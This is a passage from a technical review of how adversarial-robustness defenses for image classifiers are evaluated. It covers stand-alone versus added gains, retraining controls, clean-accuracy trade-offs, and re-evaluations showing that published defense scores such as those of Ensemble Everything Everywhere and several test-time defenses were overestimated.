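Three of the study's four authors, Kaleel Mahmood, Phuong Ha Nguyen and Marten van Dijk, had also created BUZz, and they took the attack set-up from their BUZz paper. People usually know best how to get good results from their own method, though that doesn't make these results wrong, and the team published its code. BaRT came without source code, so the team had to rebuild it from the paper and from correspondence with its inventors, and adapt it from large photographs to images 32 pixels wide. We would learn more from an independent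 group repeating the comparison than from a closer reading of this one.

**Two defenses lack a matching baseline.** $D_i - V$ isolates a defense's effect only if the defended and undefended networks are otherwise the same. For ECOC, the researchers used an ensemble of four smaller networks taken from its inventors' code, because ResNet56 would have been too large for predicting single bits. They then subtracted the score of an undefended ResNet56, so the loss of 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 mixes the effect of the codes with that of the smaller networks. The right baseline would have been an ensemble of the same small networks without the codes.

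The k-WTA test compared a defended network in PyTorch with an undefended one in Keras, a different software library. The researchers attributed the defense's slightly poorer results to this difference, since the PyTorch network's clean accuracy was also about 5 points lower. That hardly accounts for losses of 12.4 points under MIM and 24.3 points when the attacker held 75% of the training images. But without an undefended network in PyTorch, we can't tell how much of the loss is due to k-WTA.

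### A defense that fell from 62% to 11%

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a classifier that processes four versions of an image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with random noise, small shifts and changes in color and contrast. This defense was tested without adversarial training against a strong white-box attack.

The defense also uses the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers' features often still indicate a dog. So the defense attaches a small classifier to each of several layers and combines their outputs with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. Then, for each class, it takes a lower-ranked score, such as the third highest, instead of the average, so an attacker gains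 little by fooling one layer very thoroughly.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their defense reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, under AutoAttack at 8/255. These scores rivaled those of the best adversarially trained models of the time. With what they call "simple adversarial training on top", they reported about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the previous records by 5 and 9 points.

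Those four numbers already gave some reason for doubt. PGD training raised the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from nearly 0% to 45.8%, but here adversarial training added only 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. The two methods might have been protecting the same images, the lighter form of adversarial training might have been less effective, or the scores without adversarial training might have been too high.

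The reported robustness figures were too high, at least for the version of the defense that outsiders could test. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its inventors' published code and confirmed that AutoAttack gave results similar to those in the code's documentation. They then checked for gradient masking by plotting how the loss changes around an image, and found a spiky surface where a gradient attack easily gets stuck.

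They also altered the model so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and ran the original evaluation on it. It passed this test only 60% of the time, so a failed attack was poor evidence that an image was safe. They then built a stronger attack in steps:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
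| The same, aimed at a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Aiming the PGD attack at a copy of the model without CrossMax lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points, more than any other change to the attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, made adversarial images for that easier model, and found that many also fooled the original. CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find more than it had removed them. None of the steps needed a new technique. The scores come from 100 test images and ten runs each, so they are uncertain by a few points, which is too little to explain a fifty-point difference.

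Testing the defense without adversarial training made this result easy to interpret. An ordinary network scores about zero at this budget, so the defense's gain dropped from about 62 points to about 11 under the new attack. If the defense had been combined with adversarial training, the model's score might have stayed high and hidden much of this drop. The original paper also tested the defense without adversarial training but still overestimated it, because AutoAttack was too weak for this model.

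The result makes the paper's record scores doubtful but leaves its main claim unresolved. The inventors got 72% with larger models and longer training, and 78% and 51% by also using adversarial training. They released neither those models nor the training code, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test them. Combining the defense with adversarial training might work no better than adversarial training alone, or it might work a few points better, and testing the defense alone doesn't measure that difference.

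The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total permitted change grew with every stage. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. An attack that exceeds its limit can make a defense look worse than it is. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. To guard against this kind of mistake, Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and evaluate them with a separate program.

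Fort maintains that the defense keeps some real robustness under a properly limited attack, and 11% and 14% are more than an ordinary network has. He also reports that successful attacks on it often change an image in ways that make sense to a person. The images Zhang and colleagues published only partly support this. In one, a cat takes on features of a dog, but in others the change looks like meaningless noise.

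### Objections to leaving adversarial training out

The most practical objection is that people who deploy classifiers combine defenses. They want to know how well the finished system resists attacks, and they can't learn that from a stand-alone gain. Mahmood and colleagues answer that they weren't trying to build the strongest system. That is fair, but it concedes the objection, because, as invented defense X showed, someone who already uses adversarial training can't judge a defense by its stand-alone result.

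Gains from different papers are easier to compare when each defense is tested without adversarial training, provided that the attacks are equally good, because ordinary networks all start with near-zero accuracy against a white-box attack. Adversarially trained networks can start far apart. The 2017 network and the best one now on RobustBench differ by almost 30 points, and if two papers added defenses to networks that different, their final scores would mostly reflect the gap between the networks. A deployer still has to test the chosen defense on the network that will be deployed.

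Another objection is that defenses should be compared with adversarial training, which has held up for years, rather than with an undefended network. Zhang and colleagues write that every empirical defense not based on adversarial training has eventually been broken. BaRT's 18-point gain on CIFAR-10 may be real and still not matter to anyone who could train a network adversarially instead.

This objection is correct and easy to meet by testing an adversarially trained network as a separate baseline rather than as part of the defenses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did this kind of test when they compared their scores without adversarial training to those of adversarially trained models. Their approach was sound, although the scores were unreliable. A fair comparison should also count the computation per image, since BUZz-8 runs eight networks on every image and an adversarially trained classifier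 runs one.

The hardest objection to answer is that some defenses may work only in combination with adversarial training. A defense could add nothing to an ordinary network but several points to an adversarially trained one. A stand-alone test would miss this positive interaction and reject a useful defense.

ECOC gained nothing on its own on CIFAR-10 in the nine-defense study, but this may be due more to one implementation than to a need for adversarial training. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) attribute the limited robustness of earlier versions to their design and report that ECOC ensembles have advantages over ordinary ones. They later improved the architecture and made the networks in the ensemble more diverse. They also designed a form of adversarial training specifically for ECOC ensembles,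 which made them more robust against adaptive attacks. Adversarial training improves ordinary networks too, so this gain is not evidence of a positive interaction with ECOC.

Mahmood and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which He and colleagues combined several weak defenses and found that the result was still not strong against a white-box attacker. Adversarial training is not a weak defense, so the study doesn't settle whether combining it with other defenses works. But it suggests that any claim that a combination will work needs its own evidence.

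Neither a low score without adversarial training nor a high score with it shows whether a defense depends on adversarial training. Someone who believes it does should measure how much the defense improves on adversarial training alone. If adversarial training is built into a defense's design, removing it may leave an essentially different method. Testing the defense without it then has no clear meaning, and the fair comparison is between the full defense and ordinary adversarial training.

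## Retraining a defense needs, and its cost in clean accuracy

A defense that doesn't use adversarial training may still need the network to be retrained. Random resizing and padding, a step in the Distribution Classifier (DistC), shrinks a CIFAR-10 image from 32 pixels wide to between 19 and 25 and fills the space around it with zeros. When Mahmood and colleagues put this step in front of their ordinary ResNet56 without retraining it, clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to about 71%. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 93.6% to about 82%. The networks had learned from full-size images and did badly on smaller ones.

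Changes to the architecture can do even more damage. k-WTA sets most of a layer's outputs to zero, including many that later layers were trained to use. ECOC replaces the ten class scores with a 32-bit code, which an ordinary network has no trained weights to produce.

Six of the nine defenses in the study (ADP, BaRT, BUZz, DistC, ECOC and k-WTA) need some retraining. ComDefend, Feature Distillation and Odds work with the existing classifier. The study's rule is to retrain only where a defense requires it, which leaves much to the tester's judgment.

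### Two ways to retrain BaRT

BaRT's inventors started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the training images) on transformed images, applying up to five random transformations to each. Mahmood and colleagues first copied this recipe, starting from networks already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST images. The results were poor, so they also trained new networks from scratch on transformed images:

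| Network | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.78% | 93.56% |
| BaRT, pretrained and then trained further | 62.65% | 77.80% |
| BaRT, trained from scratch | 70.53% | 80.41% |

The pretrained CIFAR-10 network labeled 98.87% of its training images correctly, 36 points more than on test images, so it had badly overfitted. Training from scratch recovered 8 points. That doesn't prove pretraining was the problem, because the new network was also trained for 200 epochs on transformed images instead of 50.

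Those 8 points come from the training recipe, not from BaRT. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have attributed them to the defense, and a third recipe might reduce the loss further. The measured loss of clean accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the loss a defense requires, and researchers should report how hard they tried to reduce it.

### What the nine defenses cost

The table gives the change in clean accuracy for each defense, in percentage points, relative to the undefended network on the same dataset. The number after BaRT is how many transformations are applied to each image, and the number after BUZz is how many networks it uses.

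| Defense | Retraining | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Three networks, trained together | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| ECOC | Four small networks | −3.7 | −1.4 |
| ComDefend | None | −4.3 | −0.5 |
| k-WTA | Whole network | −5.3 | −0.5 |
| BaRT-1 | Whole network | −7.1 | −3.2 |
| BUZz-2 | Both networks | −7.7 | −8.2 |
| DistC | Small second classifier only | −9.6 | −0.9 |
| BUZz-8 | All eight networks | −17.1 | −15.8 |
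| BaRT-4 | Whole network | −17.7 | −10.6 |
| Odds | None | −21.4 | −18.1 |
| Feature Distillation | None | −21.5 | −8.2 |
| BaRT-10 (BaRT-8 on Fashion-MNIST) | Whole network | −44.1 | −22.1 |

These losses have different causes, and more retraining would fix only some of them. BaRT-10 applies so many distortions to each small image that it probably destroys some of the information needed to recognize it. BUZz-8 loses accuracy mainly through its voting rule, which rejects an image when its eight networks disagree, as they often do on clean images. In the BUZz paper, a single such network, retrained with a secret transformation, still reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

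ADP is the only one of the nine defenses that raised clean accuracy, to 94.3% on CIFAR-10. But it uses three networks where the baseline uses one, and averaging several ordinary networks usually raises accuracy too. Three ordinary networks would have been a better baseline for judging how ADP's diversity penalty affects clean accuracy.

DistC recovers some of the clean accuracy lost to random resizing with little retraining. It leaves the main network unchanged and trains a second classifier, with one hidden layer of ten nodes, on 10,000 images. This raised clean accuracy under random resizing from about 71% to 83% on CIFAR-10 and from about 82% to 92% on Fashion-MNIST. To match the original DistC paper, Mahmood and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the images that the undefended network already classified correctly, and got 87.48% on CIFAR-10 and 97.76% on Fashion-MNIST. Comparing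 87.48% with another defense's accuracy on the whole test set would understate DistC's loss of clean accuracy by about 4 points.

The rule of retraining the classifier only when a defense requires it suits Feature Distillation poorly. The defense was designed for large photographs and without retraining, so the study didn't retrain the classifier either. On 32-pixel images, the compression lowered clean accuracy by 21.5 points, more than BUZz-8 did. Retraining the classifier on compressed images would probably recover some of that loss, as it did for BaRT. It seems fairer to offer retraining to every defense that alters the image, and to report results with and without it.

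### Retraining can add robustness by itself

Retraining that restores clean accuracy may also make a network harder to attack. How much depends on what is in the training images.

Noise training alters images at random, which is much milder than the attacks used in adversarial training, even when the changes to each pixel value are just as large. A linear classifier shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Moving every value up or down by 8 levels changes the total by

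$$\text{about } 8\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\ \text{ at random,}\qquad\qquad 8\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\ \text{ under attack.}$$

In a linear model, random changes to the inputs mostly cancel out in the weighted sum, while an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all push the sum the same way. With 3072 inputs and weights of equal size, the attack moves the sum $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as far as random changes of the same size typically do. Real networks are not linear, but the comparison suggests why training on noise can give some protection and still fall far short of adversarial training.

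Training on transformed images can also help because compression and denoising destroy fine detail. A network trained on their output has to rely on coarser features, which may be harder to change within a small perturbation budget. Its weights also differ from those of a network trained on ordinary images, so adversarial images made on an attacker's substitute model may transfer to it less well, whether or not the defense transforms images at test time. BaRT's transformations include noise, so its retraining is also partly noise training.

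Mahmood and colleagues suggest two reasons why BaRT does better than DistC. The first is that BaRT retrains the whole network, while DistC leaves the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, almost unchanged. They are not surprised that a network with the same convolutional layers as the undefended one has similar robustness. The second is that BaRT uses many more kinds of transformation. Their experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

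The adversarially retrained network in the BUZz paper is a borderline case. It learned from attacks on other networks, so it did not have PGD training, but its retraining wasn't required either, since an ordinary ResNet works well without it. The retrained network's clean accuracy was 86%, about 7 points below the undefended network's.

### Switch the defense off

To find out how much robustness comes from retraining, a researcher can take the retrained network, switch the defense off, and attack it again. Call its robust accuracy $R_T$. The stand-alone gain then splits into two parts:

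$$R_D-R_0=\underbrace{(R_T-R_0)}_{\text{retraining}}+\underbrace{(R_D-R_T)}_{\text{defense at test time}}$$

In a hypothetical example, an undefended network scores 26%, retraining alone raises the score to 38%, and adding the transformations raises it to 44%. Retraining accounts for 12 of the 18 points gained and the transformations for 6. The network's owner might well keep the retraining and drop the transformations, especially if that also restores some clean accuracy.

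The nine-defense study has no such control. BaRT-4's gain of 18.4 points against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 could come from the random transformations, the retraining, or both. A full comparison needs several control models, but this one takes little extra work because the retrained network already exists and only the attack needs rerunning.

The researcher still has to rerun the attack on the retrained network, which serves as the control. An adaptive attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the model under test, and a substitute trained on the full defense may imitate the retrained network poorly. Reusing the old adversarial images may therefore make the control look more robust than it is.

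The control's robust accuracy can also be misleadingly low. A network trained only on transformed images may misclassify many ordinary ones even without an attack, which lowers its robust accuracy. BaRT's original recipe mostly avoids this by leaving some training images untransformed. For other defenses, researchers can mix ordinary images into the retraining data, and they should report the control's clean accuracy either way.

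Some defenses, such as k-WTA and ECOC, cannot be turned off, because k-WTA's activation function is part of the network and ECOC's code is the network's output. Their control is a network of the same size with an ordinary activation function or output layer, trained in the same software for the same number of epochs.

### When "adversarial retraining" means training on denoised images

*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense for which this control would be especially useful. The defense uses a denoiser, a network that tries to turn an attacked image back into the clean original. The team observed that attacks corrupt an image's fine detail more than its coarse structure, so their denoiser splits the image into coarse and fine components at three scales, extracts features from each, and combines them to rebuild the image.

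The denoiser first learns to reconstruct clean images. The researchers then freeze it and retrain the classifier on images "processed through the denoiser network with adversarial attacks", which most likely means images that were attacked and then denoised. They call this adversarial retraining, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as retraining on denoised images so that the classifier adapts to the denoiser's output.

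Both descriptions are partly right. The denoiser leaves its own marks on an image, so the classifier needs retraining to adapt to them, as it does with BaRT. But a denoiser rarely removes an attack completely. If the retraining images contain traces of an attack, the classifier also learns to resist those traces, which is much closer to adversarial training.

Pramanick and colleagues report that this retraining raised accuracy under attack by 10 to 12%. Their detailed results show a wider range, from 6.5 to 15.2 percentage points across three datasets and four attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 74.81% to 83.29%. Two further experiments would show where the gains come from:

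- Retraining the classifier on denoised images that nobody had attacked would show how much comes from getting used to the denoiser.
- Attacking the retrained classifier without the denoiser would show how much robustness the classifier has gained for itself.

The paper includes neither, and it also gives no clean accuracy for the defended system. The 92.11% it lists for CIFAR-10 is the accuracy of the undefended ResNet34, repeated beside every defense, so readers can't tell how much the denoiser or the retraining reduces accuracy on clean images.

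A more serious problem is that the four CIFAR-10 scores for the system without retraining are each exactly 10.00 points higher than the scores the paper gives elsewhere for ordinary adversarial training. On the other two datasets, six of the eight scores also differ from those for adversarial training by a whole number of points. Separate measurements reported to two decimal places would almost never show this pattern. A mistake in preparing the tables could explain this, but whatever the cause, the gain from retraining needs to be measured again before anyone relies on it.

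### Check which images were attacked

Defenses will still differ in clean accuracy after each has received the retraining it needs. Adjusting for this difference requires knowing whether the researchers attacked the whole test set or only images that the model already labeled correctly. Researchers don't always report this, but the model's accuracy under a very weak attack can reveal it.

The adaptive scores in the nine-defense study cover only correctly labeled images, but the pure-attack scores seem to cover the whole test set. The difference shows on CIFAR-10 under the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which was almost harmless in this study because it makes small changes that rarely fool any network but the attacker's substitute:

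| | Clean accuracy | Score under the pure attack | Score under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Feature Distillation | 71.3% | 67.5% | 96.6% |

The pure scores are close to clean accuracy and the adaptive scores are close to 100%, so only the adaptive scores need to be multiplied by clean accuracy. Multiplying a pure score by clean accuracy would count the same errors twice.

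### What a ratio hides

Under the pure attack with untargeted PGD, BaRT-10 scored 41.4% and the undefended network 45.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But BaRT-10 classifies only 48.7% of clean images correctly, so it keeps 85% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 49% for the undefended network.

The ratio misleads here as it did for the invented defense X, and the rest of the BaRT family shows how badly:

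| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 45.5% | 49% |
| BaRT-1 | 85.7% | 60.8% | 71% |
| BaRT-4 | 75.1% | 55.6% | 74% |
| BaRT-7 | 61.1% | 47.6% | 78% |
| BaRT-10 | 48.7% | 41.4% | 85% |

From BaRT-1 to BaRT-10, clean and robust accuracy both fall, while the ratio of robust to clean accuracy rises throughout. BaRT-1 is more accurate than BaRT-10 on both clean and attacked images, yet ranking them by this ratio would put BaRT-10 first. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a frog has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy, so its ratio is 100%.

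A defense gets a higher ratio if it misclassifies difficult images even before any attack. The images that BaRT-10 still classifies correctly after ten distortions are probably the easiest in the test set, and the undefended network may also classify those well under attack. A fairer test would attack both models on only the images that both classify correctly when clean.

For detectors, the ratio can exceed 100%, because rejecting an attack counts as a success for the defense. BUZz-8 scored 92.8% under this attack and had a clean accuracy of 75.7%, a ratio of 123%.

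Still, the ratio is a useful diagnosis: BaRT-10's 85% suggests that its designer should work on clean accuracy first.

### Trade-off curves and matched points

A better way to compare defenses is to plot each one's robust accuracy against its clean accuracy at several settings. BaRT's four versions form such a curve, and BaRT-1 is the best of them against this attack because it has the highest clean and robust accuracy. For other defenses, the settings to vary include the number of networks in BUZz and the threshold at which a detector rejects an image.

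Defenses can be compared at similar clean accuracies. DistC has 83.2% clean accuracy, close to BaRT-1's 85.7%. It scored 50.6% under attack, 10 points lower than BaRT-1 under the same attack. Comparing DistC with BaRT-10 instead would have made DistC look good only because BaRT-10 is a poor version of BaRT.

In an even closer match from the BUZz paper, a pair of networks with different architectures and a single network that rejects images below 95% confidence both lose 7 points of clean accuracy, leaving each with about 86%. The best attack succeeded on 37% of images against the pair and 23% against the single network, so their robust accuracies are about 54% and 66%. The single network with a confidence threshold is therefore more robust for the same loss of clean accuracy, at least against attackers who do not aim for confident mistakes.

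If no two settings match, a mixture of two models can serve as the comparison. For example, sending a random half of all images to the undefended network and the other half to BaRT-1 would average 89.2% clean accuracy and 53.2% robust accuracy under the pure attack, which uses the same adversarial images against every defense. By changing the proportions, an owner could reach any point on the straight line between the two models' results. A defense below that line is hard to justify against this attack.

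ComDefend has 88.5% clean accuracy and scored 49.8%, while a mixture with the same clean accuracy would score about 55%. ECOC has 89.1% clean accuracy and scored 55.4%, about 2 points more than a comparable mixture would, which is too little to rule out chance. An adaptive attacker might find weaknesses in a mixture that testing on a fixed set of images doesn't reveal, so a researcher should attack the mixture itself before recommending it.

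### The delta metric

A single number can also combine the two kinds of accuracy. The BUZz paper defines $p$ as the clean accuracy of the undefended network, $\gamma$ (gamma) as the drop in clean accuracy that the defense causes, and $\alpha$ (alpha) as the attack success rate on images that the defended model labels correctly before the attack.

Without an attack, the defended model labels a fraction $p-\gamma$ of images correctly. An attack then succeeds on a fraction $\alpha$ of those, leaving $(p-\gamma)(1-\alpha)$. The metric, $\delta$ (delta), is the total drop from an undefended network with no attacker to a defended one under attack:

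$$\delta=p-(p-\gamma)(1-\alpha)=\gamma+(p-\gamma)\alpha$$

The right-hand side separates the accuracy lost by adding the defense from the accuracy lost to the attack. A lower $\delta$ is better. For BUZz with two networks, $p$ is 0.93, clean accuracy is 0.85 and the attack succeeds 32% of the time, so $\delta = 0.93-0.85\times0.68$, or about 0.35.

BUZz has almost the same delta with four networks (0.23) as with eight (0.22). Attacks succeed more often against the four-network version (14% vs. 7%), but its clean accuracy is 5 points higher, which offsets the difference. When two defenses have similar deltas, Mahmood and colleagues suggest choosing by whichever of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ matters more to the user. Most users would presumably choose the four-network version here, since it also needs half the computation.

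Since $p$ is the same for every defense on a given base network, ranking defenses by delta gives the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy on the whole test set. Subtracting a defense's delta from the undefended network's delta gives the defense's stand-alone gain, $R_D-R_0$.

It also describes a world in which somebody attacks every image. If attackers alter only a fraction $a$ of the images, a defense improves overall accuracy when

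$$a>\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+(R_D-R_0)}$$

BaRT-1 lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.1 points and raises it under the pure PGD attack by 15.3, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 32% of images. BUZz-8 lowers clean accuracy by 17.1 points and raises accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack by about 46, so its threshold is about 27%. Few image classifiers face attacks that often. But this calculation weights all mistakes equally, and an owner who would lose far more from a successful attack than from an ordinary error could reasonably accept BUZz-8's lower clean accuracy at a much lower rate of attack.

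## Defenses added to a model that is already adversarially trained

Some defenses don't change the classifier's weights. A researcher can download an adversarially trained network, attach the defense, and subtract the network's score without the defense from its score with it. This is the simplest way to measure an added gain, $R_{DA}-R_A$. Both models have the same weights, so a difference between them can't come from randomness in training or from a larger network. The base model often has a published score, so readers can calculate the gain when a paper doesn't report it.

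The subtraction is only as good as the attacks behind it. A measured score is the true robust accuracy plus an error $e\ge 0$ for the adversarial examples that the attack missed, so

$$\text{measured gain}=\text{true gain}+e_{DA}-e_A$$

The error in the base model's measured robustness is usually small, because researchers have spent years attacking such networks. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, later attacks have lowered the AutoAttack scores of plain adversarially trained networks by at most 0.13 points, but they lowered the score of one network with an added defense by 7 points. The two errors therefore don't cancel, and the measured gain from adding a defense tends to be too high.

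### Nine test-time defenses, measured again

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defenses that do extra computation on each image at test time. They attacked each defense on CIFAR-10, mostly using 1,000 test images, and compared the result with the score of the network underneath. Five of the nine had a base model that was already robust:

- The defense by Kang and colleagues passes the network's features through an extra layer, designed so that slightly different starting points settle into the same end state.
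- Wu and colleagues shift the image to raise the network's loss summed over all ten classes. They expect this to undo a wrong prediction more easily than a right one.
- The anti-adversary layer, by Alfarra and colleagues, shifts the image to make the network more confident in whatever label it already predicts.
- Hwang and colleagues train a second network to tell attacked images from clean ones, then alter each image until it looks clean to that network. They call this AID-purifier.
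- Mao and colleagues alter the image until several distorted copies of it have similar features, and features unlike those of other images.

All scores in the table are robust accuracies in percent at 8/255. The last column gives the time needed to classify an image, as a multiple of the base model's.

| Defense | Published | Re-measured | Base model alone | Added gain, re-measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
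| Alfarra | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 8× |
| Mao | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | −1.0 | 407× |
| Kang | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | −1.7 | 2× |
| Wu | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | −2.0 | 46× |
| Hwang | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | −5.5 | 40× |

According to the published scores, the five defenses improved on these base models by 2.7 to 12.6 points, but none improved on its base model under the new attacks.

It's less certain that the defenses did harm. The tests used 1,000 images, so the one-point loss with Mao's defense is ten images, which could be chance. The loss of 55 images with Hwang's defense is hard to explain that way. Croce and colleagues also had to run Mao's defense on batches of 50 images instead of 512 to fit it on one graphics processor, and they say this may have weakened it. But their transfer attacks reproduced Mao's published scores with the smaller batches, so the change probably mattered little.

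All of the robustness in the re-measured scores comes from the base model, although the scores still look respectable on their own. Wu's 61.0%, seen alone, would suggest a strong defense because it is about 17 points above the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Why Kang's defense looked better than its base

Kang and colleagues tested their defense partly with a transfer attack, in which they ran AutoAttack on the base model and passed the resulting images to the defended one. This is reasonable in principle, but by default AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or the base model already misclassified the image.

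The base model was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses both clean and attacked images. RobustBench lists a TRADES network of the same size with about 85% clean accuracy. Of every 100 images, such a network mislabels about 15 without any attack and another 31 under AutoAttack, and it labels the other 54 correctly even under attack. So roughly 69 images, the 15 and the 54, reached Kang's defense with no perturbation. For the 54, the test only measured whether the defended model could label clean images.

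The other 31 images were also a weak test. AutoAttack isn't designed to make the model more confident in a mistake once it has found one, so many of these images may have been only just on the wrong side of the base model's decision boundary. A slight change to the features could move them back to the correct side.

Croce and colleagues repeated the test with APGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, which adjusts its own step size. They ran it on every image and kept the perturbation with the highest loss, even when the base model still classified the image correctly. The defended model scored 60.9% on AutoAttack's images, 7 points above its base, but 52.2% on the new images, 1.7 points below its base. The pattern was the same in a second test, which limited the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one value. The base scored 59.1%, while the defended model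 scored 66.8% on AutoAttack's images and 58.2% on the new ones.

Kang's defense was also ineffective on a larger base model. That network scores 66.56% alone and had a published score of 71.28% with the defense, but the new attack reduced the defended score to 64.20%.

The same default setting probably affected the tests of Wu's and Mao's defenses. Mao and colleagues reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.64% under PGD with 50 steps. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack and should give the lower accuracy, so a result like this is a reason to check how many of the "attacked" images are unchanged.

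### Attacking the base model is not enough

A transfer attack from the base model ignores the defense, even when every image carries a perturbation. Croce and colleagues measured how much that matters for Wu's defense, on three different base models:

| Base model alone | Gain under attacks made on the base | Gain under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0 | +2.9 | −2.0 |
| 59.2 | +6.3 | 0.0 |
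| 45.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The stronger attack used the whole defense, shortened from 20 steps to 5 to save time, and averaged gradients over the defense's random starting points. It also used BPDA. When a step of a defense gives no useful gradient, BPDA runs that step normally but substitutes a simpler function when computing gradients, often one that passes the gradient through unchanged.

The defense appears to help weaker networks most only when the attack is not adapted to it, as in the middle column. Any interaction calculated from that column would therefore be an artifact of the attack.

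Wu's defense can also introduce new errors. It moves every image, including those the base model would have labeled correctly, and may push the ones near a decision boundary onto the wrong side. An attack that fails against the base model often leaves an image correctly labeled but close to a boundary.

The anti-adversary layer shows the limits of the published evaluations most clearly, because its true gain can be worked out from its design. The layer takes the base model's predicted label and changes the image to raise the network's confidence in that label. If the base model misclassifies an attacked image of a frog as a truck, the layer makes the network more confident that it is a truck. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defended model gives every image the same label as the base model, so the two have the same robust accuracy.

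The published 79.2% therefore reflects gradient masking. The extra confidence flattens the loss, which also hampers black-box attacks that rely on the network's scores. Croce and colleagues then used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. It reduced both models' accuracy to 66.6%. Transferring APGD images from the base model reduced both to 63.7%. RobustBench lists what appears to be the same base model at 60.04%, so the published figure was probably about 19 points too high.

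Alfarra and colleagues had tried label-only attacks themselves and got 86.0% accuracy for both models. Equal scores were the right result, but clean accuracy was only 88.0%, so the attack had hardly worked on either model, and a tie under such a weak attack is not evidence about a defense. An attack should bring the base model close to its known robust accuracy before it is used to judge a defense.

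### The defenses built on weaker models

The other four defenses in the study had base models with little or no robustness:

| Defense | Published | Re-measured | Base model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Qian | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Chen (at 2/255) | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Shi | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |

Three of these base models had ordinary training and scored zero, so each defense's score is its stand-alone gain. Qian's defense changes adversarial training itself, and its base model withstood only weak attacks. Failures are much easier to see here than among the robust models. Shi's defense lost 47 points and ended near zero, whereas Hwang's lost 9 and still scored 43.8%.

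Chen and colleagues had argued that attacking their full defense was infeasible because its gradients were too hard to compute. When Croce and colleagues used the original kind of attack, the defense scored only 34.5%, compared with the published 50%. They then approximated the gradient, and the same 20-step PGD attack lowered the score to 9.5%. APGD lowered it to 5.6%.

Yoon's defense is the exception, with a gain of 33.7 points. It adds random noise to the image, removes it with a generative model in up to ten steps, and averages the network's predictions over ten runs. The noise may mask much of the perturbation, since its standard deviation is 0.25 and the attacker's budget is 0.031 on the same scale. But 33.7% is well below what adversarial training achieved in 2017, and the defense takes 176 times as much computation per image. The attack used only ten steps, so a longer one might lower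 the score further.

Later purifiers use diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu) attributes the apparent robustness of these purifiers to inaccurate gradients and improper evaluation, which were also the main problems with the nine older defenses.

The study tested different defenses on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so its two tables together don't show that test-time defenses help only the ordinary ones. Yoon's defense might add several points to an adversarially trained network, and Kang's might add nothing to an ordinary one.

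### MeanSparse and the top of the leaderboard

MeanSparse, from 2024, is a more recent add-on that needs much less computation. If the value of a feature inside the network is close to its average over the training images, MeanSparse replaces it with that average. It leaves larger deviations unchanged. The idea is that small deviations contribute little to clean accuracy, but an attacker can combine many of them.

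Its inventors attached it to some of the best adversarially trained models available and reported record AutoAttack scores. RobustBench also publishes a "best known" robust accuracy for each model, since, as its site explains, it treats adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack. For MeanSparse, the best known scores come from APGD combined with BPDA:

| Dataset and base model | Base model alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known | Added gain, before and after |
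|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | +1.6, −0.6 |
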